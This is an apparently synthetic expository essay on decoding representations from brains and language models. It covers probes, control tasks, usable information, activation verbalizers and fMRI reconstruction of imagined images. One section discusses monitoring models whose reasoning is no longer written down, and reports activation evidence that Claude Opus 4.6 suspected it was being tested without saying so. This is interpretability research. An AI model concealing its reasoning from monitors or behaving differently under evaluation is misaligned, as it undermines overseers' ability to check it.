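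### What an untrained network can do

The first two steps of the proof do not involve training. An untrained network with random weights also gives every prompt its own last-token state with probability one, and given enough numerical precision, SIPIT would recover prompts from it too. Such a network contains no knowledge of dogs, grammar or anything else outside it, so exact recovery of the input cannot by itself show that a network has learned anything about the world.

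If a network's state determines its input, it also determines whatever follows from that input. For example, the list of moves in a chess game fixes where every piece stands, so an untrained network's state, which determines the list, also determines the board position. A sufficiently powerful decoder could recover the position by learning the rules of chess itself, which is one reason to limit the decoder's power.

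Nikolaou and colleagues conclude instead that when a probe fails to find something about the input, the information is still there. This is a useful correction to the idea that later layers discard what they do not need. But it also makes a probe's success less informative, because if information about the input is always there, only the ease of finding it can distinguish one network from another.

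One reply is that the theorem only requires two states to differ, and the difference may be too small to matter. A whole book could be written as the digits of a number between 0 and 1 and marked as a point on a ruler. The exact position of the mark would determine the book, but nobody could measure more than the first few digits. A neuron that receives noisy signals would have similar trouble telling apart states that are very close together. On this view, the relevant test is how many inputs a reader with a realistic amount of noise could distinguish, and an untrained network might do badly on it.

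The reply is right that exact recoverability is the wrong standard for a brain. It has less force for an artificial network, whose later layers receive the earlier ones' activations with only tiny rounding errors, so even a gap of 0.001 can be usable. The smallest gap in Llama-3.1-8B grew more than 600-fold between the first and last layers, but part of that growth could reflect larger activations in later layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi avoided this problem by dividing by the average distance between two photographs. To attribute the gaps to training, a researcher would also have to compare them with the gaps in the same network before training.

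Even large gaps between the activations for different inputs would not establish that the network has learned about the world. If a city's districts had arbitrary code numbers, spacing the numbers out would make them easier to distinguish despite noise, but they would still contain no information about where the districts are.

### Putting activations into words

People who study language models usually have the prompt already, so recovering it is of little use to them. They want to know how the model has interpreted it. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why this has become more urgent at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models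 at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

One such tool comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a single state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and has to produce the original state. If **h** is the state, **ĥ** the reconstructor's version and **h̄** the average state, the score is

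1 − E‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² / E‖**h** − **h̄**‖²

where E denotes an average over many states. Always guessing the average state scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Nobody knows the correct description of a state, so the researchers could not train the verbalizer on correct answers. They first trained it to summarize the text leading up to the state, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to make it more likely to write descriptions from which the reconstructor came closest to the true state, and trained the reconstructor at the same time. Final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

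A description can get a high value on this score without making sense. The two copies could develop a private code, and in early runs without the summaries, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the score went up. To check for a code in the final version, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words.

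A description can score well and still contain false statements. One state came from a text about Korean historical records, and its description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals that did not appear in the text. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific names and quotations. Scores improved during training, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat.

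The scoring helps explain this. If a state reflects "Korean royal history" but no particular book, naming a famous book on the subject may still lead the reconstructor to roughly the right state. Consistent with this, deleting true statements from a description hurt the reconstruction most, and deleting false statements hurt it more when they were on the right theme than when they were unrelated. These differences were too noisy to show whether any single statement was true. The verbalizer is a language model, and it adds plausible details much as an image generator adds dry grass behind a giraffe.

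Asking a direct question can make this worse. *Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about a state. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one about a response on how to get past electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Small changes in the wording of a question changed the oracles' test scores by as much as 10 percent. An oracle can also guess the answer from the question, such as "yes" when a researcher asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian. A verbalizer that mentions Russian without being asked provides better evidence.

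Readers can't check statements about what the model "believes" against the prompt, as they can with statements about the prompt itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues indirectly checked one such belief, the suspicion that a conversation is a test. They sampled 50 states from each of many transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 and looked for descriptions of those states that mentioned an evaluation. Such descriptions appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 actual tests, including seven in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting test questions to sound like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

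These results show that the descriptions change with how test-like a conversation is. They are weaker evidence that the model suspects a test, because the verbalizer could be making that inference itself. If a state merely reflects the format of a multiple-choice chemistry question, a verbalizer trained on many such questions might call it an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely when the verbalizer has only one state to work from.

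In practice, researchers use the descriptions to form hypotheses, giving more weight to themes that recur at neighboring tokens, and then look for other evidence. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its answer, and before the prompt contained any obvious hint of it. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

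## How simple the map must be

A verbalizer is itself a large language model, so when it reads a state of the model under study, it can draw conclusions which that model never drew. A linear decoder only computes a weighted sum, so it is far less able to do this. Partly for that reason, neuroscientists use linear decoders more than any other kind, and many researchers who study artificial networks also prefer them.

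### What a weighted sum can and cannot read

Linear decoders are the usual test for explicit information, because a downstream neuron could compute the same weighted sum. These decoders miss information in more complicated formats, but Kriegeskorte and Douglas see this partly as a strength, because when a decoder works with only one format, any information it finds must be in that format. They would also allow simple nonlinear decoders, if a single neuron could do the same computation.

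*Exclusive-or* is the standard example of information that no weighted sum can recover. Suppose two neurons each either fire (1) or stay silent (0), and a light is on when exactly one fires.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Light | Neuron 3 (fires only if both others do) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | on | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | on | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | off | 1 |

Anyone who observes the first two neurons knows whether the light is on, but a linear decoder cannot get every row right. It outputs "on" when *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> is above some threshold *c*. The first row requires *c* to be at least 0, and the next two require *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> each to be greater than *c*. Their sum is then also greater than *c*, so the decoder gets the last row wrong. Adding the third neuron makes linear decoding possible, because *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>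 − 2*r*<sub>3</sub> is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. The third neuron adds no information, since its activity follows from the other two, but it makes the information they carry explicit.

### Total information and usable information

The data processing inequality puts this in general terms. If *y* is a property of the stimulus, *r* is the activity at one stage and *t*(*r*) is anything computed from that activity, then

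I(*y*; *t*(*r*)) ≤ I(*y*; *r*)

With an unlimited decoder, later visual areas could therefore never beat the retina, so the scores would not show what those areas are for.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this reasoning to BERT, a language model from Google. They assumed that BERT gives every word in every sentence a unique list of numbers, its activations, which is close to what Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for models like GPT-2. Since BERT computes the activations from the sentence, and the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, both contain the same information about grammar. A perfect probe would therefore reveal only facts about English, not about BERT.

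Real probes can have the same problem. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. When the probe could use the whole activation, it was right every time at all 32 layers, so its score didn't show where the relevant processing happened. A probe limited to a single direction in the activations distinguished between layers and was informative mainly in the first half of the network.

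Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the amount of information depend on the reader. Let *V* be the set of predictors that the reader is able to use. Then

H<sub>V</sub>(*y* | *r*) = min<sub>*f* in *V*</sub> E[−log *f*(*y* | *r*)]

I<sub>V</sub>(*r* → *y*) = H<sub>V</sub>(*y*) − H<sub>V</sub>(*y* | *r*)

Here *f*(*y* | *r*) is the probability that predictor *f* assigns to the true value given the activity, and E is an average over examples. H<sub>V</sub>(*y*) is the uncertainty that remains with the best predictor in *V* that ignores the activity. The difference is the *usable information*. If *V* contains every possible predictor, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of bell-curve noise, it is proportional to *R*², the share of the variance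 in *y* that a linear regression explains.

Suppose the four rows of the exclusive-or table are equally likely. For a reader limited to weighted sums, the first two neurons then contain 0 bits of usable information about the light, and all three together contain 1 bit. The total information is 1 bit in both cases. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. It has the same total information as the plain text, but someone who can only read plain text gets almost nothing from it until it is decrypted. Processing can therefore create usable information, which is how a later visual area can be better than the retina for telling cats from dogs.

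In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes identified the input token very well from the earliest layers, worse from the middle layers, somewhat better from later ones, and worse again near the end. If the middle layers had lost the token's identity, the later layers could not have recovered it. Since a language model's states almost always determine its prompt, the dip in the middle is much more likely to come from a change in how the token's identity is encoded, which makes it harder for a linear probe to read.

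### Control tasks and the argument for stronger probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried to measure how much a probe can achieve without using the structure it is supposed to find. They trained probes on activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a collection of English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech. For a *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be a preposition. A probe can learn such labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

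| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the larger network raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on memorizing random labels. The network's slight advantage is therefore little evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there, and most words are nearly always the same part of speech.

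Pimentel and colleagues think that researchers should use the best probe they can get. If *q* is a probe, its average error in bits, H<sub>q</sub>(*y* | *r*), is never smaller than the true remaining uncertainty, so

I(*y*; *r*) ≥ H(*y*) − H<sub>q</sub>(*y* | *r*)

A better probe raises the right-hand side and brings it closer to the true value, so deliberately weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse. They see no difference, in terms of information, between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. They also object to penalizing memorization, since people have to memorize words to learn a language.

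Instead of using control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with word vectors that ignore context, using the strongest probes they could train. Their estimate of the information about grammatical relations between words was higher for BERT in all eleven languages, but by at most 12 percent. For parts of speech, the estimate was higher for BERT in only five languages and lower in the other six. The true amount can't be lower for BERT, because one can compute the word from BERT's activations. The shortfall must come from how hard the information was to extract with the available probes and examples. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work define ease of extraction properly.

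I<sub>V</sub> is one such definition, and it resolves most of the disagreement. The strongest probe is right for estimating total information, but for a language model we already know roughly what that total is. To find out what a particular reader could use, we should use a probe as strong as that reader. *Conditional probing* (2021) combines this approach with a baseline by comparing a probe given only, say, the word's identity with one also given the activation. The difference measures the usable information that the activation adds.

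Control tasks may not isolate a probe's own ability to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads out parts of speech by prompting a language model. This method was 74.5 percent accurate on random labels, which would make it one of the least selective probes, but other tests in the paper suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. The paper's explanation is that the activations may help with the control task too. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers also supports this, because a word's random label is easier to look up when the word's identity is easier to read.

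Researchers still haven't agreed on how complex a probe should be, according to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports results for both linear probes and small networks. In one test, both used the same activations to predict which of four directions a language model would move in a grid maze. The linear probe reached 80 percent accuracy and the network 86 percent. Other researchers design controls to check for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written reasoning will work. Transplants of early states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and these did worse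 than the real probes in all 50 comparisons.

### How much a linear decoder can fit

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 71 percent of the random labels right, so a weighted sum is a weaker restriction than it sounds. This is because a straight line can divide a few points into two groups in most of the possible ways. With three points in a plane, not all on one line, it can make all 8 divisions. With four points, no three on a line, it can make 14 of the 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two it can't make are exclusive-or and its reverse.

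For *m* points in *n* dimensions, the number of possible linear splits is at most

2 × [C(*m* − 1, 0) + C(*m* − 1, 1) + … + C(*m* − 1, *n*)]

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) contains a proof of this limit. Points in *general position*, which means without coincidences such as three on a line, reach it. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) restates the underlying theorem, which Thomas Cover published in 1965.

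For 100 activity patterns in 99 dimensions, the formula gives 2<sup>100</sup>, which is every possible split. Counting equations gives the same result. A linear decoder with 99 weights and an adjustable threshold has 100 free parameters, and each pattern supplies one equation. If the patterns are in general position, these equations have a solution whatever the labels are. With 49 dimensions, the decoder can still produce exactly half of all splits.

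A brain region in an fMRI study can contain hundreds of voxels, and a language model's state can contain thousands of numbers. With that many values, a linear decoder could perfectly fit labels that a researcher assigned to 100 scans by flipping a coin. It would do no better than guessing on new scans with new coin flips, so only success on held-out data counts as evidence. Even that success can come from memorization. In the control task, a probe that had memorized the random labels also did well on new sentences, because they contained many of the same words.

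### What reads the activity in a transformer

In an artificial network, researchers don't have to guess what the next stage can compute. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, point out that transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, pass much of their information through fixed weighted sums. Attention copies information between positions by multiplying states by a fixed table of weights, and the output layer multiplies the final state by another such table to score possible next tokens.

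Suppose that one of these steps reads the feature "France" from the state **h** with weights **w**. The step receives only **w** · **h**, so a change to **h** affects the step only if it changes this sum. The same weights apply in every context, so the model has to express the feature along the same direction for this step to pick it up, whether the text names France or refers to "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The theorem of Saurez and colleagues covers only features that a linear step can already read, so it assumes linear readability and does not prove it. But it does explain why training would push a model toward such features.

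To test the idea, they trained a small transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 like the hours on a clock. They replaced the usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy on held-out problems, yet in some runs a linear probe on the same states was right only about 20 percent of the time. In other runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. The information was present in both kinds of run, because the model used it to answer correctly.

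Ordinary transformers also process their internal states nonlinearly. Between attention steps, each state goes through a small network with a hidden layer, which can compute exclusive-or. A linear probe can therefore fail to decode information that the next layer can use.

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, on which networks represent all their features this way, from a weak version, on which they represent some of them this way. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, for the latitude and longitude of places, and for many other things. But they have also found counterexamples to the strong version. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some models represent numbers along a spiral.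 The weak version is compatible with these counterexamples, which also makes it hard to refute, and finding a direction for one feature in one model doesn't show that another feature has one. The best-known mathematical arguments for linearity apply only to a model's last layer.

One example in the survey shows how much depends on the researcher's choice of property. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game played with black and white pieces. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. Linear probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were 99 percent accurate. Color is an exclusive-or of who owns the piece and whose turn it is. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and it is black's turn, or if it belongs to the opponent and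 it is white's turn. A model could thus make both owner and turn explicit without making color explicit.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a linear readout was enough in 62 of 72 combinations of a model and a task. In 61 of these, the model's own output weights were enough to decode the answer from its intermediate states, and the other needed a fitted linear map. Five more combinations required a small nonlinear network. In the remaining five, every decoder failed, although the researchers could still steer the model toward the right answer by adding a vector to its activations.

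### The case against the decoder's dictum

We know much less about what reads the activity in a brain, so the argument for the decoder's dictum uses a linear decoder as a stand-in for the brain's own readout mechanisms. Ritchie and colleagues accept that neurons can plausibly compute weighted sums, but they object that linear decoders are informationally "greedy", meaning that they exploit anything in the recordings that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

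Their main example comes from an area that neuroscientists understand unusually well. Neurons in V1 respond to the orientation of edges, and those that prefer similar orientations sit together in columns. The columns are too small for fMRI to resolve, yet linear decoders can tell from V1 scans whether a person is looking at, say, a left-tilted or a right-tilted grating. Ritchie and colleagues list three explanations:

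- Each voxel contains slightly more columns of some orientations than of others, and the decoder adds up these small imbalances.
- V1's map of the visual field has a large-scale bias, so that the response to an orientation depends on where in the field it appears.
- The decoder picks up responses to the edges of the stimulus, where the grating meets the background.

Neuroscientists agree that V1 represents orientation. But if either of the last two explanations is right, the decoder's success depends little on the columns that represent orientation. If we can't tell what a decoder is using even in V1, we can learn very little about what a less familiar area represents from the fact that decoding works there.

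Most neurons in MT+, a region specialized for motion, are sensitive to its direction, compared with fewer than half of those in V1. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI with 86 percent accuracy in V1 and only 65 percent in MT+. A large-scale response bias present in V1 but not in MT+ appears to explain the difference. The dictum therefore can't be rescued by applying it only to the area where decoding works best, because that may not be the area specialized for the feature being decoded.

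Failures to decode are no more reliable as evidence of what a system represents. Dubois and colleagues compared fMRI with single-neuron recordings in face-responsive areas of the monkey brain. In the areas nearest the front, single neurons clearly distinguished individual faces, but a decoder could not identify the individual from fMRI.

Ritchie and colleagues answer the objection that no careful scientist believes the dictum with quotations, including a 2007 definition of decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity". A more serious suggestion is to require that the decoded information also predict what people do. Williams and colleagues, for example, could decode the category of a shape both from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognizing objects. Decoding from the later area, but not from the early ones,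 depended on whether the person had answered correctly, which suggests that the answer relied on the later area.

Ritchie and colleagues count this as evidence but think it is still too weak. For instance, V1 activity can predict whether somebody is experiencing a visual illusion, but this might be because V1 affects later areas that determine the response, not because V1 represents the illusion. More generally, information can correlate with behavior even if the brain must reformat it before using it.

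They propose connecting the *arrangement* of activity patterns to behavior through a psychological model. Each pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per signal, and psychologists have long modeled judgments as distances between points in a similar kind of space. Carlson and Ritchie trained a linear decoder to separate two categories of object, then measured how far each object's pattern was from the boundary between them. Standard models of decision-making predict that people will respond faster to stimuli far from the boundary, since these are the clear cases, and the participants did. In another study, Sha and colleagues asked people how similar various animals and objects were. The brain activity that best matched their answers varied gradually along a single scale from inanimate to animate.

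This is an improvement because the model predicts behavior, which the decoder was never fitted to do. I don't think it fully solves the problem, and Ritchie and colleagues don't claim that it does. The brain area in the earlier example passively receives spillover from a response to an apple's ripeness. Distances between patterns in that area could also predict how quickly a person decides to eat the apple, even though silencing the area would change nothing.

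The case against the dictum is also stronger for fMRI than for other recordings. The puzzles about orientation and motion arise because a voxel blends the activity of many neurons, so the decoder receives signals that no neuron receives. A probe on a network's activations uses the same numbers that the next layer receives. But the probe may still find a direction that the next layer ignores, or rely on a different property that correlates with the one in its labels.

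### Decoding with features the brain does not use

Greed is also a problem for decoders that work through a set of features, as a simulation shows. The stimuli are the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999, and the "brain" stores each as a pattern of 17 binary digits. An observer who knows nothing about binary describes each number by its five decimal digits. The observer fits a linear regression on 90 percent of the numbers to predict each binary digit from the decimal digits. For each of the remaining 10,000 numbers, the observer compares the predicted pattern with the actual patterns of all 10,000. On average, the correct pattern matches the prediction better than about 70 percent of the others do, compared with 50 percent by chance.

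This works because decimal and binary notation are related. Every number from 70,000 up has a 1 in the highest binary place and every number below 60,000 has a 0, so the first decimal digit nearly determines that binary digit. But no part of the system stores decimal digits. A neuroscientist who got the same result from real voxels might easily conclude that the brain area uses a decimal code. The result excludes only a completely arbitrary relation between the features and the activity.

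Gauthier and Ivanova (2018), in *Does the brain represent words?*, found the same ambiguity in real scans. They used fMRI data from people reading 384 sentences, and fitted ridge regressions to predict seven models' sentence features from the scans. The models had learned tasks such as translating English, matching captions to images, and judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. To score a decoder, they ranked all 384 sentences by how well each matched its output and noted the correct sentence's rank. Guessing would give an average rank of about 192. Every decoder beat this except the one for a model trained to detect sentiment, and the best reached about 100.

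The readers were not translating the sentences and retrieving images for them at the same time. The models' features partly predict one another, so activity that tracks what they share is enough to decode all of them to some degree. The four best models did not differ significantly, even though they had learned different tasks. Gauthier and Ivanova conclude that researchers should specify which process produces the features and which uses them, then test that account against the activity.

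### Predicting activations from properties

One way to compare rival features is to reverse the probe and predict a network's activations from properties of the input. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) do this with a ridge regression they call an *encoding probe*. They measure the share of variance in the activations that the regression fails to explain, then remove one set of properties and fit it again. If the unexplained share rises, the removed properties helped predict the activations in a way the others could not.

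Their results with wav2vec2, a model of speech, show why this is needed. An ordinary linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, each at its best layer. These scores aren't comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers, so they don't show that the model devotes more of its activity to speakers than to sounds. The order was reversed with the encoding probe, where removing the speech sounds raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker did.

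The two methods differed most in a version of the model that the researchers had retrained to identify speakers. In its top layers, almost nothing except the speaker's identity helped to predict the activations. An ordinary probe could still decode the speech sounds from them well above chance, because a probe can succeed even when a property has only a slight effect on the activations.

Encoding probes can also separate the effects of correlated properties. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that seems to find grammar in BERT might only be detecting which word is present. Shen, Bentum and colleagues predicted BERT's activations from word vectors and grammatical properties together. Removing the grammatical properties made the predictions worse, though removing the word vectors made them worse still. Word identity therefore does not account for everything the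 grammatical properties explain.

These comparisons depend on which properties the researchers included and how they described them. A set with more numbers has more chances to explain variance. The binary simulation also predicted activity from properties, and the decimal digits explained some of the variance even though they weren't stored anywhere. An observer who also tried binary digits would have predicted every pattern perfectly, which is a good reason to test several rival descriptions. A property that explains a large share of the variance may also have little effect on what the network does, because a later layer could discard most of the variation it receives and respond only to the faint trace.

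## Reconstructing what is imagined, dreamed or misperceived

When a decoder reconstructs the picture a person is viewing, the neural activity might represent what the person experiences or only reflect the light reaching their eyes. Illusions, mental images and dreams separate these possibilities because people report something that is not in front of them. If a decoder trained on ordinary pictures reconstructs what they report, the activity reflects something other than the current stimulus.

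### Illusions

*Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity* (Cheng, Horikawa and colleagues, 2023) used drawings that make people see lines and colors that are not there. In some, two sets of parallel lines meet, one shifted by half the spacing, and people see an extra line along the boundary. In others, the red parts of a black pattern seem to spread into a transparent red surface.

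The researchers fitted ridge regressions for each of seven people to predict the features of an image-recognition network from fMRI activity. They fitted them using 3,200 photographs and no illusions. They assumed people see most photographs roughly as they are, so decoders fitted to the photographs would also capture how activity relates to what people see. An image generator then turned the decoded features into pictures.

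To score the line illusions, Cheng and colleagues found the most prominent orientation in each reconstruction. When the illusory line was at right angles to the real ones, 61.1 percent of 275 reconstructions, each from a single eight-second viewing, were closer to the illusory orientation than to the real one. This is only modestly above the 50 percent that random orientations would give, but the orientations clustered around the illusory and real directions instead of scattering. When the researchers gave the generator features taken from the drawing instead of from brain activity, with noise added to match the decoded features, the proportion was near zero, so the generator did not invent the line. The proportion also fell when the drawing had only three lines, which weakens the illusion, and it was lower in parts of the picture where people should see no illusory line.

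The results for color were less consistent. In one design, the reconstructions for all seven people contained more of the illusory red surface than reconstructions of a control drawing did. In another design, this was true for only three of six people. Reconstructions from areas V1 to V3 contained almost none of the spreading color in that design, although those from V2 and V3 reproduced a real red surface well.

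The drawing still caused the activity, and someone who understood the visual system well enough could predict the illusion from the drawing. The experiment supports the more specific conclusion that the drawing evokes activity resembling what a real line evokes, as one would expect if the visual system treats the illusory line as a line. Participants had confirmed beforehand that they saw the illusions, but in the scanner they only had to spot repeated pictures. The researchers therefore could not check whether a reconstruction with a strong illusory line came from a moment when the person saw one clearly.

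### Imagined pictures

Shen and colleagues had three people learn words for 25 pictures they had already seen, 10 photographs and 15 colored shapes. On each trial, the screen showed all the words, with one in red. After the words disappeared, the person imagined the picture that matched the red word for eight seconds. The words changed places from trial to trial, so the position of the red word did not reveal which picture the person was imagining. The researchers averaged the scans for each picture and applied decoders they had fitted to scans of people looking at photographs.

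In two-way comparisons, human raters matched the reconstruction to the right imagined shape 83.2 percent of the time, compared with 91.0 percent for seen shapes. Matching by pixel correlation was right only 51.9 percent of the time, barely above chance. Shen and colleagues suggest that the imagined shapes may have differed from the originals in position, color or brightness. A person can recognize a star in the wrong place even if it shares no pixels with the original. Reconstructions of imagined photographs were poor, possibly because complex pictures are hard to imagine.

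This is a general problem with scoring imagery. *Seeing Without Seeing*, the November 2026 review, calls it the *proxy gap*. Let *p* be the picture that the person memorized, *m* what the person actually imagines, and ŝ the reconstruction. If *d* is a measure of distance between pictures, then

|*d*(ŝ, *p*) − *d*(ŝ, *m*)| ≤ *d*(*p*, *m*)

Researchers can measure only *d*(ŝ, *p*), the distance between the reconstruction and the memorized picture. If someone's mental image is 0.3 away from that picture, the measured error can differ from the reconstruction's true distance to the mental image by up to 0.3 in either direction. Averaging over more trials does not remove this discrepancy, because it depends on how well people remember and imagine.

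The review also compares published results on one imagery dataset for several decoders, including MIRAGE, which was designed for imagery. Raters had to distinguish the right reconstruction from one the same decoder had made from other brain activity, so a good image generator gave no advantage by itself. Chance is 50 percent.

| Decoder | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Scenes, seen | Scenes, imagined |
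|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 80.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 83.2% |
| MindEye | 79.3% | 71.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| Deep image reconstruction | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% |

The overall drops from seen to imagined pictures ranged from 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points. The comparison is not exact, because the imagined average also includes pictures that people made up from a single word, but the table shows the same pattern without them. MindEye2 was the best decoder for seen scenes and the worst for imagined ones. Imagery may evoke a weaker version of the activity that seeing does, or the brain may encode imagined pictures somewhat differently, and the review concludes that we cannot tell which from these scores.

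In every study the review covers that scored an imagined reconstruction against a picture, participants were recalling a picture they had seen before. This limits what the results show about representation, because the picture is a past cause of the activity. A causal account can therefore say that the activity is about the picture, since seeing it produced the memory. An invented picture would be a stronger test. The review proposes asking people to imagine new combinations, such as a red circle above a blue square. Researchers could then draw the correct answer for scoring without ever showing it to the participants.

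### A disputed advance

In 2024 Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima reported much better reconstructions of imagined photographs, using the recordings of Shen and colleagues. According to *Seeing Without Seeing*, their method identified the right photograph in 75.6 percent of two-way comparisons, while a rerun of the older method did so in 50.4 percent. They had added CLIP features and a step they described as Bayesian. This step is meant to sample images according to how probable they are given the decoded features, rather than search for a single best image.

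*Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025) reanalyzed the study with its released code. The study's main figures showed reconstructions from only one of the three participants, and the other two participants' reconstructions were noticeably worse. Reconstructions of pictures not shown in the paper were also worse, even for the participant in the main figures. Repeated runs on the same brain data gave different images, and the reanalysis could not consistently match the quality of the published examples.

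The original study also scored its images with the same features that its search was built to match. A test of this circularity used images made only from decoded CLIP features. These images got the CLIP score of about 75 percent mentioned earlier, but were near chance on pixel correlation.

The sampling step did very little. The program first ran 1,000 steps of ordinary optimization, and the 500 sampling steps that followed changed pixel values by an average of about 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. It also kept only the last sample, so it lost the main benefit of sampling, which is that differences among many samples show how uncertain the picture is. Removing the sampling, the CLIP features or both made no consistent difference on similarity measures that the search had not used.

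The reanalysis comes from the laboratory that developed the older method. Kamitani and Shirakawa, who took part in it, disclose this and describe it as a preprint under review. Some of its claims can be checked without trusting that laboratory, because anyone can run the released code with and without the sampling step. The suggestion that the published examples were the best of several runs is an inference from a failure to reproduce them, which an unreported setting could also explain. But the circular scoring alone makes the 75.6 percent figure weak evidence that the scans contain the details of imagined photographs. The human judgments of imagined scenes in the table above are better evidence, because the raters compared outputs from the same generator.

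### Representation as whatever a readout recovers

Researchers can tell a person what to imagine but not what to dream, so they can compare decoded dream content only with what the person remembers and reports. In 2013 Horikawa and colleagues decoded visual content from brain activity around the onset of sleep, using decoders trained on what people saw while awake. In 2017 Horikawa and Kamitani decoded dreamed objects using the features of an image-recognition network. *Seeing Without Seeing* groups both studies with methods that return labels or features instead of pictures.

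Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani take such cases as a reason to separate what activity represents from what caused it. In *Readout Representation* (October 2025), they propose that activity represents whatever a readout recovers from it. A *readout* is any procedure that turns activity into content, such as a picture or the name of an object. Their four definitions use π for the readout, *r* for the activity and true(*s*) for the correct answer for stimulus *s*.

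1. **Representation.** The activity *r* represents the content *c* if π(*r*) = *c*.
2. **Readout representation.** The readout representations of *c* are all the activity patterns for which π(*r*) = *c*. There may be a great many of them.
3. **Capability.** A system and its readout are capable of representing a kind of content if there are at least two stimuli with different correct answers, and the readout gets both right while the system is in the same background state.
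4. **Misrepresentation.** If the system and readout have this capability, activity caused by *s* misrepresents when π(*r*) ≠ true(*s*).

When a walker mistakes a rope for a snake, we can treat the walker's report as the readout of activity in their visual cortex. The correct answer is "rope", but the readout is "snake". The walker correctly reports ropes and snakes on other occasions, so the capability condition holds and the activity misrepresents the rope as a snake. If the walker looks again in a calmer state and says "rope", the new activity represents a rope. The stimulus is the same both times, so the difference in content comes from the activity and the readout.

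Onoo and colleagues contrast this with a "causal view", on which the activity represents the rope both times because the rope caused it. Few philosophers hold such a simple view. Fodor, whom they cite as a causal theorist, introduced a condition so that a state could be about dogs even when a fox had triggered it. Onoo and colleagues' proposal avoids one difficulty that Fodor's condition was meant to solve, because the content is always the single answer that the readout gives, but it does this by leaving open where the readout comes from.

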